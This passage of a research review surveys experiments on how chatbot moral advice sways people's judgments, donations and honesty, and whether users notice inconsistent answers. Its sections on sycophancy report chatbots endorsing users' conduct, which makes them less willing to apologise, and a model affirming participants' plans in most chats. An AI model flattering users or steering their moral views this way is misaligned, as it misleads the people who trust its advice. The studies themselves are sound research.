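Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not change a judgment driven by strong negative emotion, and that Japanese people may be especially hard to talk into pushing someone off a bridge. Another Japanese experiment makes both explanations less likely. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had 130 people judge both dilemmas on a six-point scale. They then showed each person a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against their judgment, using text prepared with GPT-4o. After reading the argument aloud, 32% reversed their judgment in the switch dilemma and 37% in the bridge dilemma. The difference was not significant.

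Some of these people would have changed their minds anyway. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated the bridge dilemma after a week, without any advice, 10% of ratings crossed the midpoint. Tamura and colleagues had no such comparison group. They also put more pressure on people than a screenshot does, because an experimenter sat with each participant and reminded them of their first answer before showing them the case against it. Not all 48 people who reversed in the bridge dilemma came to accept pushing the stranger, because 35 of the 130 participants had accepted it at first and saw an argument against it. Even if all 35 reversed, the other 13 must have gone from rejecting the push to accepting it.

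The exclusions in the American study could account for part of the disagreement with Ikeda. If the gap in its full sample was about 16 points, it would be close to the largest gap consistent with Ikeda's bridge result. But the exclusions can't explain all of the disagreement, since Ikeda's participants moved by up to 30 points on average in the switch dilemma without any such exclusions. Differences in the advice may also have contributed. One of Ikeda's texts in favor of the sacrifice said that sacrificing a few people is "occasionally deemed acceptable", which is a weak argument for pushing someone off a bridge. Krügel and colleagues used ChatGPT's own answers, which may have been more forceful.

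It's also unclear which side of the argument is more persuasive. In the American experiment, 25% of participants approved of pushing after ChatGPT advised against it, close to the 22.5% of Ikeda's participants who approved without advice. If Americans start from a similar level, the advice against pushing changed very little, and the advice in favour produced nearly all of the difference between the two groups. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a study of military cadets, advice to minimise deaths also raised the median judgment from 2 to 3 on a five-point scale. Judgments often moved back when the adviser then presented an alternative.

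Other evidence suggests the opposite. Wolff, in a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, found that in sacrificial dilemmas, opposing advice was especially likely to unsettle people who had first chosen the utilitarian option. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), with 6,896 participants in 12 countries, found that people moved more towards AI advice based on duties and rules than towards utilitarian advice. The findings may differ partly because advice can shift people's judgments more when it contradicts what they already think, and in the bridge dilemma that is usually advice to push.

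### Everyday dilemmas

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used conflicts between self-interest and concern for others, rather than dilemmas people rarely bring to a chatbot, such as whether to push a stranger off a bridge. One, similar to Maya's, was about whether to skip a birthday party to see a favourite band. In another, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online.

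In their first study, 189 people in the UK read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice from GPT-4o. Some participants saw only advice favouring the selfish option, and others saw only advice favouring the generous one. The researchers credited the advice either to ChatGPT or to an invented philosopher, Frederick Shields. On a 100-point scale from selfish to generous, people who read selfish advice answered about 13 to 15 points closer to the selfish end, depending on the adviser. The philosopher was no more persuasive than ChatGPT, although people rated him more reliable.

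The second study tested whether people stop listening to a chatbot that has given them bad advice. First, 490 people judged a dilemma and then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI two questions of their own. The researchers had instructed the model to give half of them useless answers. For example, it recommended "interpretive dance sessions" and at least three varieties of potted plant to someone who asked about lazy teammates. AdviceAI then gave all participants advice on another dilemma. Finally, it returned to the dilemma they had already judged and gave a sensible argument for one side.

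People rated AdviceAI as far less trustworthy when its earlier advice had been absurd rather than sensible, yet they followed its final advice about as much. Selfish advice moved judgments about 18 points towards self-interest in both cases. Generous advice moved them the other way, by about 6 points when the earlier advice had been sensible and 11 when it had been absurd. The usual effect is probably smaller, because Landes and colleagues chose the two dilemmas where AI-labelled advice had the clearest effect in the first study.

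These results are hard to compare with the trolley experiments, because an 18-point move on a scale could leave most people on the same side as before, while every change in a yes-or-no judgment is a reversal. But a small shift might be enough to change the judgment of a user who is close to undecided, as people often are when they ask for advice. Participants also had nothing at stake, and someone who has to face the uncle next Sunday might give the advice less weight.

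### Advice without reasons

A chatbot usually gives arguments with its moral advice. In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues tested whether the advice influences people because they find those arguments convincing. Their paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, analyses the answers of 1,269 people to a single sacrificial dilemma. Some participants saw a recommendation with a short justification, and others saw only the recommendation.

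Giving reasons did not make the advice more effective. Without reasons, 77% of people approved of the sacrifice when the advice favoured it and 23% when the advice opposed it. With reasons, the figures were 70% and 27%. Reasons also did not make the advice more effective when the researchers attributed it to a moral advisor, so the result is not specific to chatbots.

Krügel and colleagues think people follow advice because it relieves them of a hard choice. Someone who is torn between killing one person and letting five die can accept the recommendation and stop deliberating. A bare recommendation serves this purpose as well as a carefully argued one. The journal version, *Justification optional* (2026), cautiously suggests that advice "might offer users an easy way to escape from a moral dilemma".

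The experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The main arguments about sacrificing one person for five are easy to think of, so a recommendation for one side may have prompted people to supply the reasons themselves. They may have treated the recommendation as evidence, as they might treat a friend's opinion. Or they may have assumed that the researchers wanted them to agree with it.

A third study by Landes and colleagues makes the simplest version of the relief explanation less likely. In it, 663 people received selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons. The version without reasons had a neutral summary of the dilemma after the recommendation to keep the length similar. The absurd version said that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

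Advice with good reasons again moved judgments no more than advice with no reasons. Across those two groups, judgments moved about 8 points towards self-interest, while absurd reasons moved them about 7 points in the opposite direction. If people just wanted a way out of the dilemma, the absurd advice should have offered one too. The relief explanation could still hold if people need an excuse they can take seriously, but it is then hard to distinguish from the explanation Landes and colleagues prefer, which is that people check advice for obvious flaws and accept it as good enough if they find none. That is a kind of deference to the adviser, but it depends on the particular answer and not on the adviser's record.

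The timing of the advice is also a problem for the relief explanation, because advice should be less useful as an escape from a choice someone has already made. Participants in Tamura's experiment and in the second and third studies by Landes and colleagues had all given a judgment before they saw the advice, but many still changed it. Being asked again may have made them face the choice again.

The best evidence for the relief explanation is that people who find a decision harder are easier to sway. Tamura and colleagues found this in both trolley dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, people who were less confident in their first judgment were also more likely to reverse it. But unsure people have good reason to listen to advice even if they aren't seeking relief. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring people's discomfort before and after advice, or by offering some of them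 a coin toss instead. If people mainly want relief, the coin should work nearly as well as the chatbot.

All the advice in these studies came from GPT-4o or earlier models. Current models may write better arguments, but that might not make a short answer more persuasive if people pay so little attention to its reasons. A live conversation could be different, because the model can respond to a person's objections.

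### Whether people know that the advice influenced them

In the first experiment, from December 2022, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much ChatGPT influences them. In an interview with the University of Southern Denmark, one of the researchers called this their most interesting finding.

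Because participants were randomly assigned an answer, the two groups should have held similar views before reading it. If people could tell how the advice had affected them, the judgments they said they would have made without it should be about the same in both groups. But these judgments still differed between the groups in both dilemmas and with both advisors (p < 0.01 each time). The gap shrank significantly in only one of the four comparisons, the bridge dilemma with the moral advisor.

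The 80% figure is weak evidence without this comparison. At least 38% of people would have judged the bridge dilemma differently depending on which ChatGPT answer they saw. Without advice, each of them would still have made one of those two judgments, so on average the advice needs to have changed the judgments of only about 19% of the people who read it. The 20% who say they would have judged differently are about the right number, but many of them must be people whose judgments the advice did not change. If most of them had been people the advice swayed, their corrected answers would have closed most of the gap between the two groups.

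Excluding participants is a problem here too. If people who agreed with the advice were more likely to pass the final questions, the remaining groups would have differed before they read it. Some of those who said they would have made the same judgment without the advice would then have been right.

Landes and colleagues avoid this problem in their third study by recording judgments before and after the advice. Most participants denied that AdviceAI had affected their answer. The three groups denied it almost equally strongly, even though two had moved towards the advice and one had moved away from it. People who read good reasons were more likely to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but they did not change their judgments significantly more than people who got no reasons. Since the average shifts were small, many of the denials may have been roughly accurate, but people's reports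 were still a poor guide to how the advice had affected them.

In Ikeda's study, people who tend to worry about making wrong decisions were more likely to say they would have chosen differently without the advice, while trust in AI made no difference. Because this measure relies on people's own reports, it may identify those who are readier to admit that advice influenced them, rather than those it influenced most. The similar result from Tamura and colleagues is more convincing because they compared people's judgments before and after the argument. They also found no link with trust in AI.

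People seem to think others are easier to influence than themselves. In the same experiment, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without advice, but only 67% thought the other participants would have. Most (79%) also considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

ChatGPT was three weeks old at the time of that study, so most participants could have had only a little experience with it. An expert who commented on the study for Science Media Centre Spain noted that it doesn't report how well participants understood how ChatGPT produces its answers. But more experience may not make people harder to sway. Tamura and colleagues found that people who had used a chatbot before were neither more nor less likely to reverse their judgment. However, 84% of the younger participants had used one, compared with 12% of the older ones, so the effect of experience is hard to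 separate from that of age.

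## What live conversations do to people's views and behaviour

In most experiments so far, people read one written answer and then gave a judgment. In a live conversation, the user can object or add facts, and the model can respond with new arguments or concede. These exchanges could raise or lower *advice uptake* (how far a person's judgment or behaviour moves towards the advice). Live conversations have changed what people say about moral questions, sometimes for weeks, but the evidence that they change behaviour is more mixed.

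### Chatbots told to change people's minds

In an experiment by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, April 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same act again.

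For four of the acts, the researchers had told the chatbot to persuade the participant to change their rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For the other four, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings of the acts the chatbot had defended fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the chat and were 6.8 at the follow-up. Only 26 people had rated any of the acts low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness, and their ratings of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 right after the chat and to 4.7 at the follow-up. These shifts ranged from 0.74 to 1.58 standard deviations at first and from 1.04 to more than 2 after two weeks. Ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats.

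Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over time. The shifts were larger at the follow-up, but the additional change was not statistically significant in either direction, so the data only show that the effect lasted. It was also modest in that the average ratings stayed on the same side of the midpoint, and people still thought the acts the chatbot had defended were quite immoral.

The chatbot almost always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness of the design. Extreme ratings are partly due to chance, so they tend to become less extreme when people repeat them. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. But spending five minutes thinking about an act might also soften an extreme view, whatever the chatbot says, and the chats about cats and dogs can't rule that out. A better test would have the chatbot push some people further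 in the direction they already favoured.

The other April experiment, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoids this problem by pushing similar people in different directions. The researchers gave one version of GPT-4o duty-based principles and another version utilitarian ones. They measured people's moral leanings with 20 dilemmas about harmful acts. In half of the dilemmas, the harm produces a large benefit, so a utilitarian would accept it and someone guided by duty would reject it. In the other half, the benefit is too small, so both would reject the harm. A method called process dissociation turns the answers into two scores:

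U = R₂ − R₁

D = R₁ / (1 − U)

R₁ is the share of dilemmas with a large benefit in which the person rejects the harm, and R₂ is the same share for dilemmas with a small benefit. U is the person's utilitarian leaning and D is their duty-based leaning. Someone who rejects the harm in 6 of the 10 dilemmas with a large benefit and 9 of the 10 with a small one has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86. With two scores, researchers can tell whether people who reject a sacrifice care more about duty or less about consequences.

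In the first study, 124 people answered the dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each one with one of the two models, in two or three exchanges on average, and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone once more. These are their average leanings on a standardised scale, where 0 is the overall average and 1 is one standard deviation:

| Leaning | Model | Before | After the chats | Two weeks later |
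|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Duty-based | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based | Utilitarian | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Duty-based | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each model strengthened the leaning it argued for and had no clear effect on the other. Right after the chats, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their duty-based leaning and 0.98 in their utilitarian leaning. Two weeks later, these differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues suggest that utilitarian leanings last longer, because only the duty-based leaning fell significantly between the last two sessions. But the declines were similar, at 0.23 and 0.16, so this is weak evidence that one leaning lasts longer than the other.

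The researchers describe the lasting effect as internalisation, meaning people had made the principles their own. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so they may have remembered the model's arguments or their own last answers. A stronger test would use new dilemmas at the end.

A second study, with 274 Americans, looked for effects on subjects the models had not discussed. Compared with an added group that had no chats, people who talked to the duty-based model had a duty-based leaning 0.77 standard deviations higher, and people who talked to the utilitarian model had a utilitarian leaning 0.67 standard deviations higher. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies, on subjects including abortion, vaccination and gun ownership. The researchers estimated that the stronger duty-based leaning lowered willingness to vote for each of the 11 by about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a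 seven-point scale. They found no such effect for the utilitarian model.

These policy estimates are less certain than the effects on responses to the dilemmas. The researchers randomly assigned the models but not people's leanings, so they had to estimate how leanings affect policy views from the correlation between the two. That correlation could have other causes, such as religion.

The main limitation of both experiments is that the researchers told every chatbot which position to argue for. An ordinary chatbot whose verdicts vary would not argue for the same principle every time. If it defended duty in one dilemma and consequences in the next, its effects on a person's overall leaning might largely cancel out. It could still change the person's judgment of each dilemma, and the direction of each change would be partly a matter of chance.

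### Willingness to apologise

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half talked to a model that endorsed what they had done about as often as leading commercial systems do, and the rest to a model set up to disapprove.

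People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point, or 10%. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. The effects were larger, at 1.5 to 2 points on being right and 1 to 1.5 points on repair. People may be easier to sway about a stranger's conflict than about one they remember, but these conflicts also differed in that the researchers had chosen ones where Reddit users blamed the narrator.

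Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received disapproving advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Writing a letter for a study is closer to making up with someone than ticking a box, though not as close as sending the letter.

Participants preferred the advice that made them less conciliatory. They rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI rather than a human lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgments.

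Models often side with both parties when each tells their own version of a quarrel, so these effects could add up. If Maya and her sister both ask a chatbot about the cancelled babysitting, each may come away less willing to ring the other.

However, the experiments compare flattering advice with disapproving advice and have no neutral group, so the difference could arise because disapproval makes people more apologetic, flattery makes them less so, or both. The researchers tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. It is also unclear how many of the people in the live chats should have apologised, since the researchers heard only one side of each conflict.

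*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who had no chat. Its 1,500 participants each faced ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing, forecasting and sharing money with a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. The chatbot then gave 63% more arguments for that side than against it. People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Moral decisions did not differ significantly from the rest. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, and 82% predicted that the chatbot's advice would push people further apart.

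When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, this convergence shrank, but people still did not move further apart than those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something even from slanted advice and partly correct for the slant. This might apply less well to quarrels than to investment decisions, because people in a quarrel have past behaviour to defend and a chatbot that has heard only one side has fewer facts to offer.

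### Following advice in daily life

People who get personal advice from a chatbot often say they followed it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) studied 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of this group said they had followed its advice. People who discussed relationships reported following it about as often as those who discussed health.

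In a control group that had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% also reported following the chatbot's advice, so that figure is weaker evidence of influence than it sounds. Some of this advice was probably easy to follow, and some people may have wanted to please the researchers or misremembered what they did. The 16-point difference is also hard to interpret, because following a suggestion about a hobby differs from following one about a marriage.

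Many people might have done the same thing without the advice. A user who is already planning to talk to her sister may mention this, and the chatbot may then recommend it. People were more likely to follow advice they had found surprising, which is some evidence that this isn't the full explanation. But the study didn't randomly assign anyone to receive the opposite advice, so it can't show how many decisions depended on what the chatbot said.

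The stakes of the advice made little difference to whether people reported following it. More than 60% said they followed advice even when an automated rating classed it as high-stakes, based on how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was. If those reports are accurate, people trust chatbots on serious questions as well as trivial ones. The advice brought no lasting benefit to their well-being compared with talking about hobbies.

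### Splitting £97 with a charity

The best evidence on moral behaviour comes from Maier and colleagues, because their participants made a decision about real money and some received no advice. Of the 572 participants, about 150 served as human advisers. The other 423 entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision.

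Before deciding, some participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 in a live text chat, some with another participant, and some with no one. The chatbot's instructions described the lottery and told it to stay on topic, but did not tell it to encourage or discourage giving.

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Another person | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
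| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and adjusting for the amounts that people in the two advice groups had named before their chats did not change this. Those first amounts correlated strongly with their final donations (about 0.83), so most people gave close to what they had first named.

Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisers (5.6 compared with 4.4 on a seven-point scale) and its advice as more convincing (5.0 compared with 3.5). The chatbot wrote about eight times as many words and was more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its recommendations. It also affirmed participants' plans in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. The human advisers did not openly challenge participants very often, and the chatbot never did.

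Over a third of the people with a human adviser did not believe they were talking to a human, even though the researchers had assured them the study involved no deception. Leaving these people out did not change the main results.

The paper's title says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, which is a bit too strong. Talking to the chatbot lowered the average donation by £4.60 compared with no advice, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to have made people much more generous, but it could have reduced their donations by as much as a third. A Bayesian analysis also found only weak evidence of no effect. The data were 2.4 times as likely if the chatbot had no effect as under the alternative the researchers specified. The evidence that the chatbot and the human advisers had the same effect was somewhat stronger,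 with a ratio of 5.2.

### How a perfectly consistent model can give varied advice

When the researchers put the decision to ChatGPT-5.5 directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 runs. In the live chats, it named an amount 64% of the time, and these amounts averaged £36.7 with a standard deviation of £18.4. A standard consistency test would therefore have shown no variation, even though the model's advice to real users varied a great deal.

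This is possible because the variance in advice has two parts, one within conversations and one between them, as it does with paraphrases. Repeating a single prompt estimates the variance within that one conversation, but not how much the advice differs between users' conversations.

Suppose a chatbot always recommends giving £10 more than the user first suggests. It recommends £20 to a user who suggests £10, and £60 to one who suggests £50. Either user would get the same answer if they repeated the conversation, so the advice isn't random, but it varies between users as much as their first suggestions do. The same could happen if the chatbot responded to people's finances, their opinion of the charity or how reluctant they sounded.

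Maier and colleagues found some support for this kind of explanation. The approximately 50 human advisers who named an amount suggested £35.9 on average, with a standard deviation of £16.3. A single model's suggestions varied slightly more than theirs, even though each adviser had their own views about charity. The researchers think the human advisers resembled the people they advised because both came from the same population, while the chatbot came to resemble the people it advised by adapting to what they said.

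The direct test may also have hidden some variation. Since £97 was the maximum gift, a model that strongly favoured giving and one that favoured it only fairly strongly might both have chosen that amount every time. Twenty identical answers also don't rule out occasional different ones. A model that chose another amount 14% of the time would still give 20 identical answers in about one test in 20.

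It is hard to say how much of the variation in the chats was a fault. Suggesting different amounts to a user in debt and a user who is well off would be good advice, but repeating whatever amount each user had in mind would be sycophancy. Researchers could separate the two by giving the chatbot the same facts about a user's finances and changing only the amount the user proposes. They could also stop each recorded chat just before the chatbot named an amount and run that step 20 times, which would show how much of the £18.4 was due to chance.

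The adaptation may help explain why the chatbot had so little effect on donations, since advice close to what someone already intends to do has less room to change what they do. Advising every user to give all £97 would have conflicted with nearly everyone's plans. Some people might have ignored the advice, but others might have given more.

### Advice that made people lie

An earlier experiment with real money found that AI advice did change behaviour. Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number (*Corrupted by Algorithms?*, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2024). One in ten participants were paid, at 50p per point, and no one could check the rolls. Honest reports would average 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

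Most participants first read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. Human advisers wrote some of the texts, and the researchers generated others with GPT-J, a small open model trained on the human advice. People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98. After dishonest AI advice, the average rose to 4.59, and the share of people reporting a six rose from 21% to 32%. After honest AI advice, the average was almost unchanged at 4.00. Human advice had similar effects, and telling people that the text came from an AI made no difference.

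Because of this asymmetry, the effects would not cancel out if a chatbot randomly encouraged half of its users to be honest and the other half to lie. Based on these averages, its users would report about 4.3, compared with 3.98 without advice. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, selfish advice also changed people's stated judgments more than generous advice did.

Leib and colleagues suggest that people want the extra money but also want to think of themselves as honest, and that dishonest advice gives them an excuse. People who had read dishonest advice rated lying as more justifiable (41 out of 100) than those who had read honest advice (28). But they gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

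This could explain part of the difference from the donation study. Keeping the £97 broke no rule, so people had less need for an excuse. The chatbot's average suggestion of £36.7 was also higher than the average donation, so its advice was more like the encouragement to be honest, which had no effect on the die rolls either.

Another difference is that the texts in the die experiment all argued for one side, while ChatGPT-5.5 could suggest a different amount to each person. If it encouraged some people to give more and others to give less, the average could stay the same even if many individual donations changed. Conlon and Schwardmann found changes of this kind. In the donation study, the high correlation between first and final amounts limits how much this could have happened, but does not rule it out.

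The results may also conflict less than they seem to. Dishonest AI advice raised reports by about 0.42 standard deviations. An effect of that size on donations would be about £10. The donation study could not quite rule out a reduction that large, though it could rule out an increase.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give real money to Save the Children. The AI systems were more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The live format and the real money therefore don't seem to explain why ChatGPT-5.5 failed to increase giving in the study by Maier and colleagues. Unlike ChatGPT-5.5, the AI systems in the fundraising study were instructed to persuade.

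## Whether people notice or discount contradictory advice

A contradiction in a chatbot's advice can make people more careful only if they see it, recognise it as a contradiction and give the advice less weight. Most users probably never see it. When researchers show people inconsistent answers, many become more cautious, but nearly all of this evidence comes from factual questions.

### Why ordinary chats hide contradictions

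Chat apps imitate a conversation, giving one reply to each question. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, argue that this design encourages users to treat a model as an expert with one settled answer, although the model picks each answer from many possible ones. The design is not technically necessary, since Bard, an early Google chatbot, could return three answers at once.

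Maya would see a contradiction only if she asked again in a new conversation and got the other verdict. This is unlikely for most questions. Two runs of the same Reddit post gave different labels about 3% to 9% of the time, depending on the model. At those rates, if one user in ten asked twice, fewer than one in a hundred of all users would see different labels.

Even someone who gets two conflicting answers may not notice the conflict. If Maya rewords her question, she may think the new wording brought out something the first version had missed. If she objects to the first answer in the same chat, a new verdict will look like a reasonable response to her objection. Answers to moral questions also tend to give both sides. Maya might read in both answers that she let her sister down and that she had a right to change her plans, with one answer stressing the first point and the other the second.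 If she reads quickly, she could easily miss that they lean in opposite directions.

### What people do when they see inconsistent answers

Swoopes and colleagues gave each of 19 people, all current or recent graduate students, one question to think about. Each person saw a single GPT-4 answer and two sets of ten answers, and was asked to imagine getting each set by asking the question ten separate times. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in trust between one answer and ten, but with so few participants, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect.

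The interviews are more informative. The model gave conflicting answers to a logic puzzle about three women and their brothers, and one participant concluded that it "has no idea what it's talking about". The same person would have been more inclined to trust a single answer, with nothing to compare it to. But one participant, whose question was who invented the lightbulb, took the differing answers as a sign of wide knowledge, and another described the conflicting puzzle answers as very lifelike.

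In the study by Swoopes and colleagues, four people got a question about work-life balance, the closest the study came to moral advice. The paper reports that disagreement among answers was more welcome in this group. One of the four trusted the model more after seeing several answers, because they could always find something to approve of. That is a worrying reason to trust moral advice, since it lets people choose the verdict they like and credit the chatbot with it.

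A larger experiment, with 252 people, used a factual contradiction, which is hard to mistake for a difference in perspective. Participants read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Participants who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable but understood the text better, perhaps because the conflict made them read more closely. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three, so a second answer may be more useful than a long list.

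People may rate an answer lower and still rely on it just as much. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured reliance directly in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* by having 308 people answer eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. Some of the model's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it was not.

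These inconsistencies arose naturally in three of the twelve wrong explanations in Kim and colleagues' study, so those three questions may simply have been easier to get right. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* by varying consistency on purpose. In August 2025, they gave 604 people a similar task in which half of the answers contradicted themselves. One answer said that people cannot scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then called the site a popular destination for divers. People agreed with the model's stated answer about 85% of the time when the response was consistent and 62% when it was inconsistent.

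The difference is proportionally larger when measured against chance agreement. Each question had two possible answers and the model was right half the time, so someone who ignored it would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. Consistent responses raised agreement 35 points above that level, and inconsistent ones raised it only 12 points. By this measure, the contradictions removed about two-thirds of the model's influence.

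But some of that drop may not reflect distrust. Someone who believed the second half of the Port Royal response would answer that diving is possible, and the researchers would count this as disagreeing with the model even though the person had relied on its text. The experiment shows that people often notice a clear contradiction and stop following the model's main answer, but it probably overstates how much they discount the model as a whole.

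### How to test moral contradictions

None of these experiments showed people two opposite moral verdicts from the same chatbot, and people might react quite differently to those. When two factual answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and people can often find out which. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, participants reached the right answer despite an error by ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in 7 of those they had checked sources. Maya has no reference work to consult about her sister. She may also think both verdicts are reasonable, in which case the contradiction might not bother her. But if she expects a moral adviser to have settled principles, it might bother her more than a factual error would.

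The closest evidence comes from the study by Landes and colleagues, in which a chatbot gave some people absurd advice, such as a recommendation of interpretive dance, and gave others sensible advice. Its final moral advice was about as persuasive in both groups. People did notice the absurdity. On a scale from −50 to 50, they rated the absurd advice −33 on average, compared with 38 for the sensible advice. After the chatbot made a sensible argument about the final dilemma, the rating in the absurd-advice group rose to about 1. People who forgive absurd advice that quickly might also forgive a contradiction. However, bad advice about one problem differs from conflicting advice about another, and people may take a contradiction more seriously when it concerns a decision they still have to make.

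In another study by Landes and colleagues, people rated selfish advice an average of 39 on a 100-point scale and generous advice 79, but those who had read the selfish advice still gave more selfish answers. To find out whether people discount contradictory advice, an experiment therefore has to measure their judgments as well as their opinions of the adviser.

A direct test could use everyday dilemmas on which a current model gives each of two verdicts about half the time. Participants would judge one dilemma, then read two of the model's real answers to the same prompt. The answers would agree for half of the participants and conflict for the rest. Researchers could later ask participants whether the two answers had agreed, to find out who had noticed the contradiction.

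Researchers could not tell from the first dilemma alone whether people had discounted the advice, because two opposite answers might cancel out even if people gave full weight to both. Everyone would therefore judge a new dilemma, read a single answer from the same chatbot and judge the dilemma again. If people who had seen a contradiction changed their judgments less than the others did, they would have learned to rely on the chatbot less. Based on the results of Landes and colleagues, detecting a halving of the advice's influence would take roughly 700 people. An extra group could read the same conflicting answers credited to two different chatbots, which would show whether people object to a chatbot contradicting itself or just to conflicting advice.

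### Whether people see AI as a moral authority

People's reactions to a contradiction probably depend on how much authority they had given the chatbot. Many say they would prefer a human adviser, but this preference weakens once they read a chatbot's advice. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) describes research by Christian Terwiesch and colleagues at the Wharton School, who in 2023 compared advice from ChatGPT and Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". In a blind comparison, randomly chosen participants preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time.

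The researchers then ran an experiment with 642 people. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred to get ethical advice from a human. After seeing the advice, 53.2% did, or 46.3% when the researchers hid its source. People apparently changed their minds because the answers were good. That seems reasonable, but a good answer is no evidence that the model would give the same advice if asked again.

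Distrusting AI advice doesn't seem to protect people much from its influence either. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people expect AI to give more utilitarian advice than humans do, and trust it less for doing so. Participants in *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* also trusted AI advisers less than human ones, but their judgments still moved towards the AI's advice.

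*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) found that more religious Americans were more open to seeking moral advice from chatbots. This held both for people who called themselves more religious and for those who prayed and attended services more often. The findings come from two surveys, conducted in March and September 2025, with 695 participants in total. The link was explained mainly by a general habit of seeking moral advice, which the researchers measured with 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. Seeing chatbots as moral authorities explained less of it.

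These surveys can't show that religion causes people to consult chatbots. Most of the measures used rating scales, so some of the link could also come from people who tend to pick high numbers on any scale. If the explanation is right, though, religious users may be more likely than others to hear a second opinion. This would expose them to other views, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal that the chatbot is inconsistent, because a priest disagreeing with a chatbot looks like an ordinary disagreement between two advisers.

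Some younger people may already trust chatbots almost as much as priests. Insights' *New Research From Barna Finds Young Christians Turning to Chatbots* reports that 40% of Gen Z and Millennial respondents considered AI advice as trustworthy as a pastor's. The Barna Group ran the survey with Gloo, a faith technology company that may have an interest in the result.

### Asking for verdicts without realising it

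People can also give a chatbot authority through the way they phrase their questions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between asking a model for a judgment and asking for help in reaching one. Maya is using the chatbot as an oracle if she asks "Was I wrong to cancel?", but not if she asks how different people might see her decision. The model's inconsistency matters less for the second question, because the answer should include both sides whichever one the model would have picked, while a verdict may depend on chance.

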